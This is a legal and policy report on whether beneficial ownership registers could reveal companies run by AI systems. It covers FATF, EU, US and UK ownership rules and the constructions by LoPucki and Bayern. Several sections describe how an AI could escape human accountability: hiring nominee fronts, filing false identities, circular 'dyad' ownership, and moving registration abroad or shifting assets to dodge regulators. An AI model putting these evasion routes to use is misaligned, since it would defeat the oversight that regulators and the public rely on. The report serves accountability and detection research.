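# Beneficial ownership registers as a check on companies run by AI

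## What ownership registers are for, and why they might reveal a company run by AI

A beneficial ownership register is a government database of the people who ultimately own or control companies. Governments set up these registers to fight money laundering, corruption and tax evasion, which are easier when no one knows who is behind a company. The designers had human criminals in mind, but AI systems can now form companies and make most of the decisions in a business. A small group of lawyers and transparency researchers has begun to ask whether a register would also reveal that an AI is running a company.

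*AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), an ACAMS Today article by Andres Knobel, uses the example of a company that sells shoes, Company 1. Company 2 holds the shares in Company 1, so it is the legal owner, the name in the shareholder records. The beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls Company 1, directly or through other companies or people. Suppose this is Ana, who owns all of Company 2. If Company 2 has no staff and no trade of its own, it is a shell company. Ana can hide a little further by paying a lawyer to hold her Company 2 shares in the lawyer's name and vote them as she directs. Ana is still the beneficial owner, and the lawyer is a nominee, a person or firm that holds shares or an office for someone else and follows their instructions.

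An ordinary company registry might lead a creditor to Company 2, and perhaps to the lawyer, but not to Ana. This is why Indicator, a publication for investigators, warns readers not to confuse a business registry with a beneficial ownership register. The search is harder across borders. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) describes police in one country who obtain a shareholder list from a second country and find that the shareholders are companies in a third and a fourth, where the authorities may never have collected ownership information.

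LoPucki recounts an experiment in which the political scientist J.C. Sharman tested how easy this kind of hiding was. Sharman emailed 54 company formation firms in 22 countries and tried to set up a fictitious consulting business without certified proof of identity. Seventeen required only a credit card and a shipping address. Sharman then formed a Nevada corporation with a nominee director and nominee shareholders, so Sharman's name appeared nowhere in the incorporation papers. One of the five largest US banks opened an account for the corporation after seeing a scan of a driver's license with an old address.

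Registers exist to close that gap. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, expects countries to ensure that their authorities can get ownership information. Its definition of a beneficial owner covers only natural persons.

A filing does no good until someone has checked it, read it and acted on it. Company 1, or an agent acting for it, first fills in a form with Ana's name and details. The registrar usually checks the form, though Open Ownership's *Predictions and facts*, a guide by a non-profit that helps governments build registers, mentions that Slovakia and the United Kingdom also involve third parties. The form's readers include police, tax agencies, procurement officials, journalists and obliged entities, which are the banks, notaries, lawyers and other businesses that must identify their customers under anti-money-laundering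 law. The wider public could also read EU registers under a 2018 directive until the EU's Court of Justice struck down that access in November 2022, according to Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026). Finally, someone acts on the information by refusing Ana an account, sending her a tax bill or charging her with a crime.

### LoPucki's forced choice

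Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, was writing about what the article calls algorithmic entities. The article defines these strictly, as companies in which an algorithm makes all the decisions without human participation and no human can modify the algorithm any longer.

LoPucki begins with the point that a company can give an algorithm an identity. In law, software is property, so it cannot open a bank account, lease a warehouse or sue. A fake human identity would get around some of this, but faking one is a crime, somebody may discover it at any time, and business partners eventually expect to meet the same person again. A company is lawful, cost as little as seventy dollars to form in 2018, and can send a different human to every meeting without anyone finding it odd.

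The company also conceals the algorithm. Where no law requires companies to name their beneficial owners, a company that has none looks like any other. LoPucki had tried something similar in Delaware with BA 230 Corporation, a test company without a board of directors. Delaware's online tax report for 2016 did not require a director's name, the state accepted the payment, and its website continued to list the company as in good standing.

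If every company must name the humans who own or control it, then on LoPucki's account an algorithmic entity has two options. It can admit that an algorithm controls it, which tells the authorities what they are dealing with, or it can commit fraud by naming a human. The false name gives investigators a specific claim to test. They can check how plausible it is that this person runs the business, for example by asking whether she knows what it sells and can get into its bank account. LoPucki expects many such people to give in under investigation, and cites a 2011 study, *The Puppet Masters*, in which investigators reported that criminals' "front men" usually confess and cooperate once the police come after them.

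A blank entry would also become informative. US securities law already has this effect for listed companies, since anyone who controls more than 5 percent of the shares must disclose it. LoPucki thinks an entity that reported a controlling stake but no humans behind it would arouse suspicion and probably be investigated.

The logic holds for companies that meet the strict definition, but applying it takes much more than a duty to file. LoPucki concedes most of this. To make the filings accurate, governments would have to collect identity documents, compare them with the issuers' records and judge whether the named person is a credible owner. Privacy law and national borders would make this harder. A company could also avoid the duty by incorporating where it does not exist. LoPucki thought disclosure was one of four necessary changes. The others were rules on how developers program advanced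 AI, a ban on algorithmic control of companies, and automated, real-time tracing of money across borders.

The evidence about confessions applies less well to companies run by AI, because it concerns people who fronted for human criminals, and the study set them apart from professional service providers. An AI system could hire such professionals. LoPucki's own article describes contracts under which an "authorized person" sends the nominee director instructions, and two individuals who each appeared as director of more than 4,000 companies. While a drug trafficker's cousin who confesses can at least give the police a name, a professional nominee who has only ever received emails might confess everything and still not know that software wrote them.

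An older objection comes from Shawn Bayern, the law professor whose work LoPucki was answering. Bayern had argued that an algorithm in control of a company can do little that it could not do with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki replied that companies without humans would be more ruthless, harder to deter and easier to copy. He may well be right about the danger, but Bayern's point still applies to detection, because one willing collaborator is also enough to fill in the register's form.

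Something close to the forced choice came up in May 2026. The developers of ClawBank, which builds financial services for AI agents, said their agent Manfred had formed a company without being directly told to. JBizNews reported that they pointed to the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a vendor's blog post, the agent filled out the federal application for a tax number by itself and no human signed the founding documents. But that application has a line for a "responsible party", who must be a natural person. So although the developer calls it a "zero-human company", its paperwork presumably includes a person's name.

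### Four kinds of AI-run company

The algorithmic entity is an extreme, and AI can take part in a company in milder ways. An article that Knobel wrote for the Tax Justice Network, *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* (2025), sets out four situations, which differ in who registers the company and who controls it:

- A human registers and controls the company, and uses AI to fake an identity for the paperwork. Knobel considers this close to the ordinary use of nominees.
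- A human controls the company, and AI automates the registration, down to the choice of name and country. Knobel compares this to shelf companies, which people form in bulk to sell later. It is already a product. doola (2026), a company formation service, announced that AI agents on a partner's platform can form US companies for their users in all 50 states.
- A human registers the company but lets only an AI control it.
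- An AI both registers and controls the company.

Automation alone does not put an AI in control of a company. If a person writes a program that buys gold below one price and sells it above another, Knobel would still consider that person to be in control. Control is harder to assign when an AI acts with substantial autonomy, in ways that even its developers cannot always predict or explain. A founder with no technical background who merely paid for such a system has no real influence over its decisions. Knobel doubts that this founder could reasonably be considered the beneficial owner on the basis of control, though the law might simply treat ownership as sufficient.

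When the AI also registers the company, there may not even be a human founder. The ACAMS Today article gives the example of an agent told only to design the most appealing shoe. The agent decides to sell the shoes to find out whether they appeal to people, and it needs a company to do that. The human who gave the instruction may own no part of that company.

Knobel sorts companies by what the AI does, but for a register, the information entered on the form matters more. Here, a company is AI-run if an AI system makes its important decisions, regardless of what is written in its papers. Combining LoPucki's and Knobel's work suggests four cases.

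| Case | What the register would hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating owner | A real owner, truthfully named, who leaves the decisions to an AI | A startup rents a shop and lets an AI agent choose the stock, the prices and the staff |
| Human front | A real person, named as owner or manager, who only carries out the AI's decisions, knowingly or not | An AI agent hires a nominee online, who forms the company in person |
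| False identity | An invented person, or a real one who does not know of the filing | An AI agent files under a made-up name with a generated passport image |
| No human owner | No human at the end of the ownership chain | Company A owns Company B, Company B owns Company A, and an AI runs both |

The delegating owner is the only one of these that is well documented so far. The shop in the table is a real one in San Francisco. Andon Labs, an AI startup, signed a three-year lease on the space, as blooloop reported, and its agent Luna then chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor. Luna also hired two full-time workers, but their formal employer is Andon Labs, according to Fortune (2026). The shop, Andon Market, is "AI-owned" according to its own website, where its motto is signed "Luna, Owner". Definitions of a beneficial owner do not cover software, so a correct register entry would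 name whichever humans own or control the business that holds the lease, rather than Luna.

Human fronts and false identities both put something untrue on record. A front is a real person who can present a genuine passport but falsely claims to own or control the company. A false identity describes a person who doesn't exist, so a good identity check might be enough to catch it.

It is disputed whether a company can last without a human owner. Circular ownership is much older than AI, and it usually hides a person. In Knobel's example, John sets up Company A, which sets up and owns Company B, and John then transfers his shares in A to B. No human appears in the chain, but an investigator can still find John because he manages the bank accounts and signs the contracts. If an AI did those things instead, there would be nobody to find. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) doubts that current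 US law allows a company to go without owners for long: a limited liability company or partnership might exist without members, but its lawfulness is uncertain after a 90-day grace period. Two companies that own each other do have members on paper, so LoPucki thought they would satisfy the law. Open Ownership knew of no precedent for an AI that owned and controlled a company without human involvement, but Knobel wrote in ACAMS Today that such companies may already exist with nobody checking.

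### Reveal, hold responsible, or investigate

Some people hope that ownership registers will reveal when an AI is in charge of a company. Others want a register to identify a human whom a court can hold responsible, or, more modestly, to provide data for an investigation that began for other reasons. A register can do well at one of these and fail at another.

LoPucki wanted to reveal companies run by AI, and the forced choice helps somewhat against human fronts, false identities and companies with no human owner. It doesn't help with an owner who delegates to an AI, because that owner falls outside LoPucki's definition and can tell the truth. *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, an advertisement by the financial firm Meow for its own service, shows how easy this can be. The operator of an AI agent answers four questions (type of entity, state, name and beneficial owner) and passes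 an identity check, and about fifteen minutes later the agent has a limited liability company and a corporate card. The beneficial owner on file is a verified human, and none of the four answers would show that the company exists for an AI agent to use.

A draft bill in Delaware would create the "artificial intelligence company", a legal form for companies managed day to day by an AI agent, according to Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026); Patibanda-Sanchez is the state's Secretary of State. If the bill passed, a company's legal form would disclose that an AI manages it, which an ownership entry does not, at least for companies that chose that form. Quinn (2026) points out in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that the draft would also exempt many of the records these companies submit to regulators from the state's freedom of information law.

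The delegating owner is the easy case for holding someone responsible. The register doesn't need to mention AI, as long as it leads to a real person with something to lose. Much of the recent writing on AI-run companies is about ensuring that such a person can be found. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a corporate form for AI agents whose owners would have to disclose themselves. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute want every company to have an identifiable human who really controls it and answers for its conduct, but that they admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to play that part. A court can punish a paid human front, but the AI system goes on making the decisions and can hire another.

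The register doesn't have to be as reliable if an investigation starts with other evidence, such as a bank's report of odd payments or a customer's complaint. Investigators don't need to know in advance that an AI is involved, and even false filings can help them, because those filings may share an address, a formation agent or an invented owner. Open Ownership gives the example of a "Miranda A. Evans" in one declaration and a "Miranda Evans" in another, whom software can match by comparing the rest of the record. Markovic recounts Hoel and Aguirre's fear that thousands of AI-run companies could shift assets among themselves whenever a regulator goes after one of them. An investigator facing such a group would care more about which companies belong together than about whether any one owner is genuine.

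## How a company can end up with no human in control

Every company starts with someone filing a form, so a company with no human owner usually begins with people who later leave. Since 2014, Shawn Bayern has been explaining how this could happen in the United States through a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members. US law lets members run an LLC almost however they like under a private contract called the operating agreement.

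### The zero-member LLC

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will do whatever a certain program decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment the program runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws, and the LLC has no members.

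The LLC keeps a company's legal rights, and its operating agreement gives legal effect to the program's decisions.

The program can be simple. Bayern requires only that outsiders can verify its decisions, and suggests an online broker of cloud computing or an automated escrow agent, both of which were feasible in 2019. A company that fails to answer a lawsuit can lose by default, so the program must be able to hire a lawyer, or the founder must put one on retainer before leaving. Other people can do the physical work. LoPucki repeats Bayern's example of software that operates vending machines, which hires someone to stock a machine, verifies that the job is done and pays them in Bitcoin.

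LoPucki's list of possible motives for handing a working business over to a program includes terrorism, curiosity, philanthropy after the founder's death, receiving the program's profits, and avoiding liability. To avoid liability, a founder might tell the program only to maximize financial return and then give up control. If the program later directed a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder intended it. German law, for example, partly addresses this by requiring shareholders who deliberately or through gross negligence let someone ineligible to be a director manage their company to compensate it for the resulting damage.

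### Does an LLC need members?

Most of the legal dispute is about the founder's withdrawal. The main critic is Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*. According to Bayern, Scherer relies on definitions such as New York's, under which an LLC is an organization "of one or more persons", and concludes that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". Scherer also expects courts to reject the whole arrangement as absurd. LoPucki agreed with Bayern that software could control companies but thought the zero-member version was questionable.

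Bayern replies that legislatures have already provided for LLCs without members. One example is the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that 24 states had adopted or were considering by 2021. Under this act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can change this period, because it isn't among the dissolution rules that the act bars the parties from altering. New York's statute contains the definition that Scherer cites, but it also describes situations in which an LLC without members does not dissolve. Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default time limit for finding one.

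These provisions mostly serve shelf companies, and Bayern concedes that a company waiting for a buyer is different from one that trades on its own. But he adds that dissolution would not end the company immediately. People who are not members can wind up its affairs, which can take years, and the company can still sue and sell its assets in the meantime.

Bayern also asks who would bring the case. Suppose an LLC run by a robot buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbors find out about the robot eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. The neighbors have no obvious claim. If a court dissolved the LLC anyway, it would have to decide whether the seller gets the house back and also keeps the money. An online business might have completed millions of transactions by then. The argument is good when applied to neighbors but weaker when applied to a government, because Bayern accepts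 that the state could seek to dissolve such an LLC, as it can with any other.

Bayern cites no court ruling on an LLC of this kind, so both sides are predicting what a court would do. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* still described the law as uncertain in 2026, which suggests no court had settled the question by then. One favorable state might be enough for Bayern's purposes, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed.

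### Two companies that own each other

A founder can avoid the argument about members by forming two LLCs whose operating agreements leave their decisions to the program. The founder makes each LLC a member of the other, then withdraws from both. Each company now has exactly one member, as the strictest reading of the statutes requires. LoPucki calls such a pair a "dyad" and thinks the LLC statutes of all or nearly all US jurisdictions probably allow it. Even Scherer seems to concede that software could effectively control an LLC. Bayern quotes an earlier post in which Scherer saw no provisions that would "obviously prevent or even discourage such a setup".

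Companies owned each other in circles long before the idea of putting software in charge, often to protect the people who ran them. If a subsidiary holds shares in its parent, the parent's directors can use those votes to keep themselves in office. Delaware therefore bars a subsidiary from voting its parent's shares, but a typical LLC statute has no such rule, and neither do some countries. LoPucki cites a US court's account of Sea Containers, a Bermuda company that could fend off hostile takeovers because Bermuda law let the company's subsidiaries vote their shares in it. In *McDermott v. Lewis* (1987), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a Delaware subsidiary to vote its shares in its Panamanian parent because Panamanian law governed the parent.

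These older circles have people inside them. Knobel's John can still be found after he transfers his shares because he signs the contracts and manages the bank accounts. In Bayern's version, a person may well still sign the contracts, but that person could be an employee or a hired agent following the program's instructions. LoPucki expects such agents to open bank accounts, meet customers and appear in court. An investigator who followed the signatures would still reach a person, but that person might have no control over the company.

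A founder can also keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, mostly strangers to one another, each of whom accepts a small payment to join. Any new decision needs the agreement of 990 of them, and the founder pays 20 to vote no every time. If they hold equal shares, each owns 0.1 percent, far too little to make anyone a beneficial owner by shareholding. In a simpler version, four sympathetic members can interfere with the program only if they all agree, and they sign contracts promising not to interfere.

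Bayern contrasts these arrangements with one in which the founder stays on as the only member. That founder could normally rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the profits, so the program's freedom depends on the founder's continued cooperation. A delegating owner is in the same position, and may leave every decision to an AI for years but can still take the company back.

Someone who wants to avoid these steps can lie. Bayern notes that a program or its promoter could name a false member, and that operating agreements are private documents. An outsider would have to discover the arrangement and prove it in court, and the people behind it would have time to rewrite their agreements in the meantime.

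### Rules that require a human director

Bayern thought his technique would not work for corporations, because corporate statutes require a board of natural persons. LoPucki disagrees, at least about Delaware. Delaware's statute puts a board in charge of a corporation unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The certificate of LoPucki's test company, BA 230 Corporation, provided for management by an LLC instead of a board, and Delaware granted the charter. That is better evidence than the statute's wording alone, but the state's acceptance of the filing does not settle whether the arrangement would survive a lawsuit.

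LoPucki designs a pair of Delaware corporations that needs no human. Parent Corporation owns all the shares of Subsidiary Corporation and issues none of its own. Each manages the other, and one program makes the decisions for both. If Subsidiary Corporation were selling a major asset, the buyer would want a lawyer's opinion that the company had authorized the sale. Subsidiary Corporation could give the lawyer its certificate and two written consents from Parent Corporation, one as manager and one as shareholder. The Model Business Corporation Act, which more than half the states have adopted, also lets shareholders agree to do without a board.

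Where a company must have a human director, LoPucki expects the program to hire a nominee. A majority shareholder in a Delaware corporation can remove a director by written consent, without notice. Some nominees also sign a power of attorney that lets someone else act in their place.

LoPucki examined eight jurisdictions outside the United States and chose the type of company in each that an algorithm could most easily control. The table combines the findings on ownership and human officers with those on moving a company's registration abroad. The findings describe the law as of 2018, when the United Kingdom was still in the EU.

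| Jurisdiction and type of company | Can two companies own each other? | Humans required | Ways to move in or out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | Yes | None | Asset sale, merger, conversion |
| Ras Al Khaimah (UAE) offshore company | Weak prohibition | None | Asset sale |
| UK company | No | One director | Asset sale; merger with companies from Europe and treaty countries; conversion in only |
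| Chinese LLC | Yes | One director and one supervisor | None |
| German GmbH | Yes | One director | Asset sale; merger and conversion with companies from Europe and treaty countries |
| Japanese LLC | Yes | One representative | None |
| Indian limited liability partnership | Yes | Two designated partners | Asset sale; merger or conversion in two steps |
| Swiss LLC | No | One managing director | Asset sale, merger; conversion out only |

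None of the eight allows a company without members or shareholders, so Bayern's zero-member LLC could not exist in any of them. But they all let one company be a member or shareholder of another. Most of their requirements for human officers are also weaker than they look. A UK company could appoint two corporate directors to outvote its human one. The designated partners of an Indian partnership must file its returns and pay its penalties, but LoPucki found nothing in the statute that gives them power over the business. Ordinary Indian companies must have a board of individuals, so LoPucki considers the partnership the easier option for an algorithm.

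Switzerland and China come closest to requiring a human with real authority. Swiss managing directors have a duty of overall management that the company cannot take away, although its members can dismiss them at any time. A Chinese supervisor checks the company's finances, oversees its directors and serves a three-year term. The other rules mostly ensure that there is a person to hold accountable, which turns a company with no human officers into one with a human front.

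An algorithm that needed a company in one of these places would have options besides a local pair. LoPucki suggests that the owner could be a company from a country that keeps no ownership records, or that the ring could run through several countries. Even if governments pooled their information, they might not see that the ring was closed, because some would never have collected shareholders' names. A civil lawsuit might still reveal this. The algorithm could also use a nominee shareholder, but a nominee may ignore instructions, or discover that they come from an algorithm and tell someone.

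### Moving to another country's law

A country that disliked these arrangements could change its law, but a company might then leave without moving its business. Company law generally follows the place of registration, and LoPucki describes four ways to change it:

- In an asset sale, the company forms a second company elsewhere, transfers everything to it and dissolves. The transaction may not appear in any public record.
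- In a merger, the company merges into another one that it has formed in the new jurisdiction.
- In a conversion, the same company continues under the new jurisdiction's law.
- In what LoPucki calls domestication, Delaware and Nevada let a company from outside the United States register there while it continues to exist at home. It can later give up either registration.

Six of the eight jurisdictions let companies move both in and out by at least one of the first three methods, while China and Japan allowed none of them. The partnership in India could move if it first became an ordinary Indian company. A company that moves can often keep trading in the jurisdiction it left. In *Centros* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse to register the branch of a company formed in the United Kingdom, even though the company planned to do all its business in Denmark.

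LoPucki concludes that rules to discover or prevent algorithmic entities would not work until nearly every jurisdiction had adopted them. Any bill that barred AI from managing companies would face the same problem. But this conclusion probably overstates how easily companies can escape such rules. An asset sale can bring a tax bill, and some contracts and licenses are hard to transfer. If a company leaves the register but keeps its warehouse, the government can still seize the warehouse. LoPucki acknowledges that governments can set conditions for foreign companies that do business on their territory but mostly choose not to. A country that wanted to know who controlled such companies could therefore require more of them than it does now.

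### What has been observed

The idea of a company without people is older than Bayern's work. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) begins with a story that Meir Dan-Cohen published in 1986 about the Personless Corporation, which buys back all its shares, fires its employees and hands its management to computers. Reyes argues that real businesses have moved partway toward this model, and classifies them by how much they automate their operations and management.

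Amazon's warehouse robots automate operations. Uber's software also replaces some middle managers by matching drivers with riders without a dispatcher, but Uber still has a board of directors. The owners of MakerDAO and Dash, two cryptocurrency organizations, run them directly, without professional managers. Metronome, which manages another cryptocurrency, leaves both operations and management to code, though people maintain and update that code. Reyes gives no existing example of an algorithmic entity as LoPucki defines it, one that no human can modify after its launch.

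Reyes thinks Bayern and LoPucki disagree partly because they have different businesses in mind. Bayern's software may still need people to maintain it or provide services, while LoPucki's must run without them. Reyes doubts that many companies of LoPucki's kind will exist soon, because software needs patches and updates that may require a human. This objection has weakened since 2021, because AI agents can now write and repair software. But an agent that relies on a commercial AI model depends on a provider that can change the model or close the account, so some humans can still modify the system that makes the decisions, even if they have never heard of the company.

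In Reyes's account, the nearest thing to a business without an owner is the Plantoid, a metal sculpture displayed in public. People who like it can send cryptocurrency to its wallet. Once it has enough money, its code opens a call for artists to propose a new Plantoid, and the winner gets the money to build one. According to Reyes, no human owns a Plantoid, though humans choose the winning proposal and make the sculpture. But the account describes an artwork with a wallet and some programs on a blockchain, so it isn't evidence that a company on a government's register has lasted without a human owner.

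In the newer cases, people seem to have delegated the running of a business to an AI. Andon Market, the shop that the agent Luna runs, is the clearest example of an AI running a business day to day, and a human-founded company is behind it. Aineko LLC, which Manfred's developers say their agent formed, is a less certain case. Even if the agent did form the company, that doesn't establish who owns it, let alone that nobody does.

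Of the four cases, only the delegating owner has been observed with an AI running the business. Human criminals are known to hide behind fronts and false identities, but an AI that hires a front or invents an owner for its own company is still hypothetical. No one has documented a company with no human owner, either. In 2025, Knobel wrote for the Tax Justice Network that we "may not be far from" companies that AI sets up and controls alone, and in ACAMS Today that AI could make the idea of a beneficial owner increasingly obsolete.

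The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists, because when LoPucki was writing, most US states did not ask who owned a new company.

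## Who counts as the owner: thresholds, control and the senior manager fallback

A government that asks who owns a company must first define "owner". Most countries' laws use FATF's definition, as Knobel notes in *Beneficial ownership definitions*. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* defines a beneficial owner as a natural person who ultimately owns or controls a customer, or on whose behalf someone carries out a transaction. A company can have several beneficial owners.

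### FATF's three steps

The definition does not tell a bank or a company how to search for these people, so FATF also sets out a procedure:

1. Look for natural persons who control the company through ownership. Countries may set a threshold for this, but no higher than 25 percent.
2. If ownership gives nobody control, or if the apparent owner may not be the real one, look for natural persons who control the company by other means.
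3. If that search also fails, identify the natural person who holds the position of senior managing official.

FATF's examples of control by other means include shares with extra votes, the power to appoint most of the senior managers, loan terms that let a lender control the company, and influence over a relative. A senior post can also count as control if its holder makes the strategic decisions. FATF admits that informal control is harder to detect, and expects it to matter less when a registry collects data routinely.

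The fallback in step 3 names a senior managing official without identifying a beneficial owner. FATF says that naming the official does not change who the beneficial owner is, and wants the entry to record only that this person holds the position.

Every step leads to a human being, because FATF accepts "only a natural person" as the ultimate beneficial owner. If a company could count as the ultimate owner, Ana could end any search by putting one more shell company above Company 2. The EU definition that Transparency International EU reproduces also covers only natural persons, and the US and UK texts refer to an "individual". These words also exclude software, although the drafters were presumably thinking of companies.

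When an AI makes a company's decisions, someone who follows FATF's steps correctly will not report the AI at step 2. They will find nobody there and go on to look for a manager.

### Counting shares

The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation of 2024 will apply from July 10, 2027, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*. Under the regulation, anyone with 25 percent or more of a company's shares, voting rights or other ownership interests is a beneficial owner. Ownership interests include a right to a share of the profits.

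The US threshold is also "at least 25 percent", under a rule that FinCEN (2022), the Treasury bureau that runs the federal ownership database, wrote to implement the Corporate Transparency Act. For a corporation, the percentage is the person's share of the votes or of the total value, whichever is greater, so a founder with 10 percent of the value and 60 percent of the votes counts as holding 60 percent. Since March 2025, only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States have had to file. FinCEN made that change permanent in August 2026, as *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* explains (Resnikoff, Barganz and colleagues, 2026).

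The UK calls its beneficial owners "people with significant control". A person qualifies by meeting any one of five conditions in Schedule 1A to the *Companies Act 2006*, including holding more than 25 percent of the shares or more than 25 percent of the votes. If a company has four equal shareholders, all four are beneficial owners in the EU and the United States, but none qualifies in the UK by shareholding because each holds exactly 25 percent.

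The laws differ more when a person owns shares through another company. Suppose Ben holds 60 percent of company A, which holds 40 percent of company X. The EU regulation's ordinary method is to multiply the percentages along the chain:

0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24

Ben has 24 percent of X, just under the threshold. If he had another stake through a separate chain, X would add the two together. Hogan Lovells gives the example of a person with 15 percent through each of two chains, who holds 30 percent in total and so is a beneficial owner.

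But multiplication does not apply if one link in the chain gives control and another gives only an ownership interest. The regulation defines control through ownership as 50 percent plus one of the shares or votes. If Ben holds 60 percent of A and A holds 40 percent of X, Ben is a beneficial owner of X because he controls a company that has more than 25 percent of it. He is also a beneficial owner if he holds 40 percent of A and A holds 60 percent of X, because he has an ownership interest in a company that controls X.

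UK law gives the same result in the first example, through a different rule, but not in the second. A person with a majority stake in a company counts as holding all the shares that the company holds. In the first example, Ben therefore counts as holding 40 percent of X and qualifies. In the second, he has no majority stake in A, so none of A's shares in X count as his unless he dominates A in some other way.

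The US rule has no formula for chains of ownership. Under *Reports of beneficial ownership information* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, a person can own or control an interest through "ownership or control of one or more intermediary entities". The natural reading is that Ben controls A's 40 percent of X because he controls A. The reversed example is less clear, because Ben owns part of A without controlling it.

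The table shows who is a beneficial owner of X on the basis of shareholding alone.

| Holding | Share of X by multiplication | EU | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of A, which holds 40% of X | 24% | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| 40% of A, which holds 60% of X | 24% | Yes | Unclear | No |
| 49% of A, which holds 49% of X | 24.01% | No | Unclear | No |
| 25% of X directly, as one of four equal owners | 25% | Yes | Yes | No |
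| 20% of X directly, as one of five equal owners | 20% | No | No | No |

The person with two stakes of 49 percent holds a slightly larger share of X than Ben does, but is not a beneficial owner under the EU regulation because neither stake gives control.

Five owners with 20 percent each would all be beneficial owners under a 20 percent threshold, as FATF points out, but none would be under a 25 percent threshold. The EU may lower its threshold for categories of company with a high risk of money laundering. The European Commission has until July 10, 2029 to assess whether to do so, and the lower threshold would normally be 15 percent or less. At that level, all five owners would have to appear in the register.

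The five can also become beneficial owners by acting together. In the EU, three who act in concert hold 60 percent of the votes, which gives them control. In the UK, if two of them agree in advance how to use their rights jointly, each counts as holding both stakes, or 40 percent. If all five agreed to vote as one AI system told them to, the agreement might well be a "joint arrangement" that made each of them a person with significant control. The register would then show that the five voted together, but not that an AI system decided their votes.

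Knobel objects to thresholds in principle. If Paul owns 30 percent of a company and Mary owns 70 percent, both count as beneficial owners under a 25 percent threshold, although Mary can always outvote Paul. Knobel therefore wants companies to report anyone who holds even a single share, as Argentina, Botswana, Ecuador and Saudi Arabia required in 2020, and then to look separately for anyone with control. Under this rule, all 1,000 members of Bayern's imagined LLC would appear in the register, and that number would at least look strange for a small business.

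### Control without shares

Thresholds identify people with a large stake, whether or not they make any decisions. The control tests come closer to identifying who runs the company. FATF's procedure calls for a search for control by other means when the search for owners has failed or left some doubt. The EU requires a company to look for such control "in parallel", even if it has already found an owner.

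The US test is the most detailed. An individual has "substantial control" over a company in any of four situations:

- The person is a senior officer, such as the chief executive, chief financial officer or general counsel, or exercises the same authority under another title.
- The person can appoint or remove a senior officer or a majority of the board.
- The person directs, determines or has substantial influence over important decisions. The rule's examples include selling major assets, merging or dissolving the company, approving its budget, taking on large debts, choosing its lines of business, setting senior officers' pay, signing significant contracts and amending its governing documents.
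- The person has any other form of substantial control.

FinCEN explains that the senior officer test identifies people with formal authority, while the tests based on appointments and decisions identify people with authority in practice. It included "substantial influence" to cover people who do not make the final decision. Its example is a person under sanctions who has an adviser form a company and keep the person's name out of the papers, but continues to influence the company through the adviser.

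In the UK, a person can also qualify through the right to appoint or remove most of the board, or through "significant influence or control" over the company or over a trust or firm that meets one of the other conditions. Under the UK government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of “significant influence or control” over companies* (2026), a person who can direct a company's activities has control, and one who can ensure that the company generally does what they want has significant influence, even without any financial interest in the result. One of the guidance's examples is a founder who has sold most of their shares but whose advice on how to vote is always or almost always followed by the other shareholders.

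If an AI system took the founder's place, the example would describe a fairly typical AI-run company. An agent such as Luna, which chooses what a shop sells and who works there, may also make several of the decisions on FinCEN's list. But it is not an individual, so the company has nothing to report about it.

The tests can still identify a human who has power over the AI. FinCEN kept a catch-all category for other forms of substantial control because people may exercise control in "novel and less conventional ways". It mentioned decentralized autonomous organizations, which people govern partly through code. A person who can rewrite an AI agent's instructions or turn it off might have substantial control under this category, even with no shares and no job at the company. The EU regulation defines control as the possibility of exercising significant influence and imposing decisions, which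 could cover the same person. No court seems to have tested these readings, and a company's lawyer could argue that occasional maintenance is not control.

The firm that supplies the AI is less likely to count. FinCEN does not expect an outside professional who provides ordinary services at arm's length to have substantial control, because it assumes that the company's officers or directors consider the advice and make the decisions. That reason no longer holds if an AI makes all the decisions. UK guidance has similar exceptions for advisers and suppliers, but they stop applying when a role is materially different from the usual one. A software supplier whose staff adjusted the agent's business strategy each week would probably be doing more than supplying software, while one that only provided access to a model would be harder to count as an owner.

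Contracts can replace ownership almost completely, as Knobel shows with Chinese companies in industries where China restricts foreign investment. Chinese citizens hold the shares in the restricted company, while foreign investors own a second company that lends it money. The restricted company pledges its assets to the lender, which also gets an option to buy the company and the right to exercise its shareholders' votes. The restricted company also pays the lender its entire pretax income for "technical services", so its shareholders receive no profit.

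Similar contracts could put an AI-run company under the control of whoever operates the AI. The EU's control test covers formal and informal agreements, but a registrar would have to obtain and understand the contracts. Knobel suggests registering everyone with a power of attorney over the company or authority over its bank accounts, which would be easier to check. For AI-run companies, this might identify the people who could stop the AI's payments, though some of them might never have used that power.

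A person who takes advice is also hard to distinguish from one who obeys. Knobel cites a Jersey case about Sheikh Fahad, who had put assets into a trust and then repeatedly asked its trustees for transactions, which they never refused. The court still found that he did not control the trust, because the trustees might have considered each request in good faith and found it reasonable. A manager who approves everything an AI proposes could make the same argument. UK guidance is stricter about shareholders who always follow someone's advice, but it helps only if the adviser is a person.

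### What each case would put on the form

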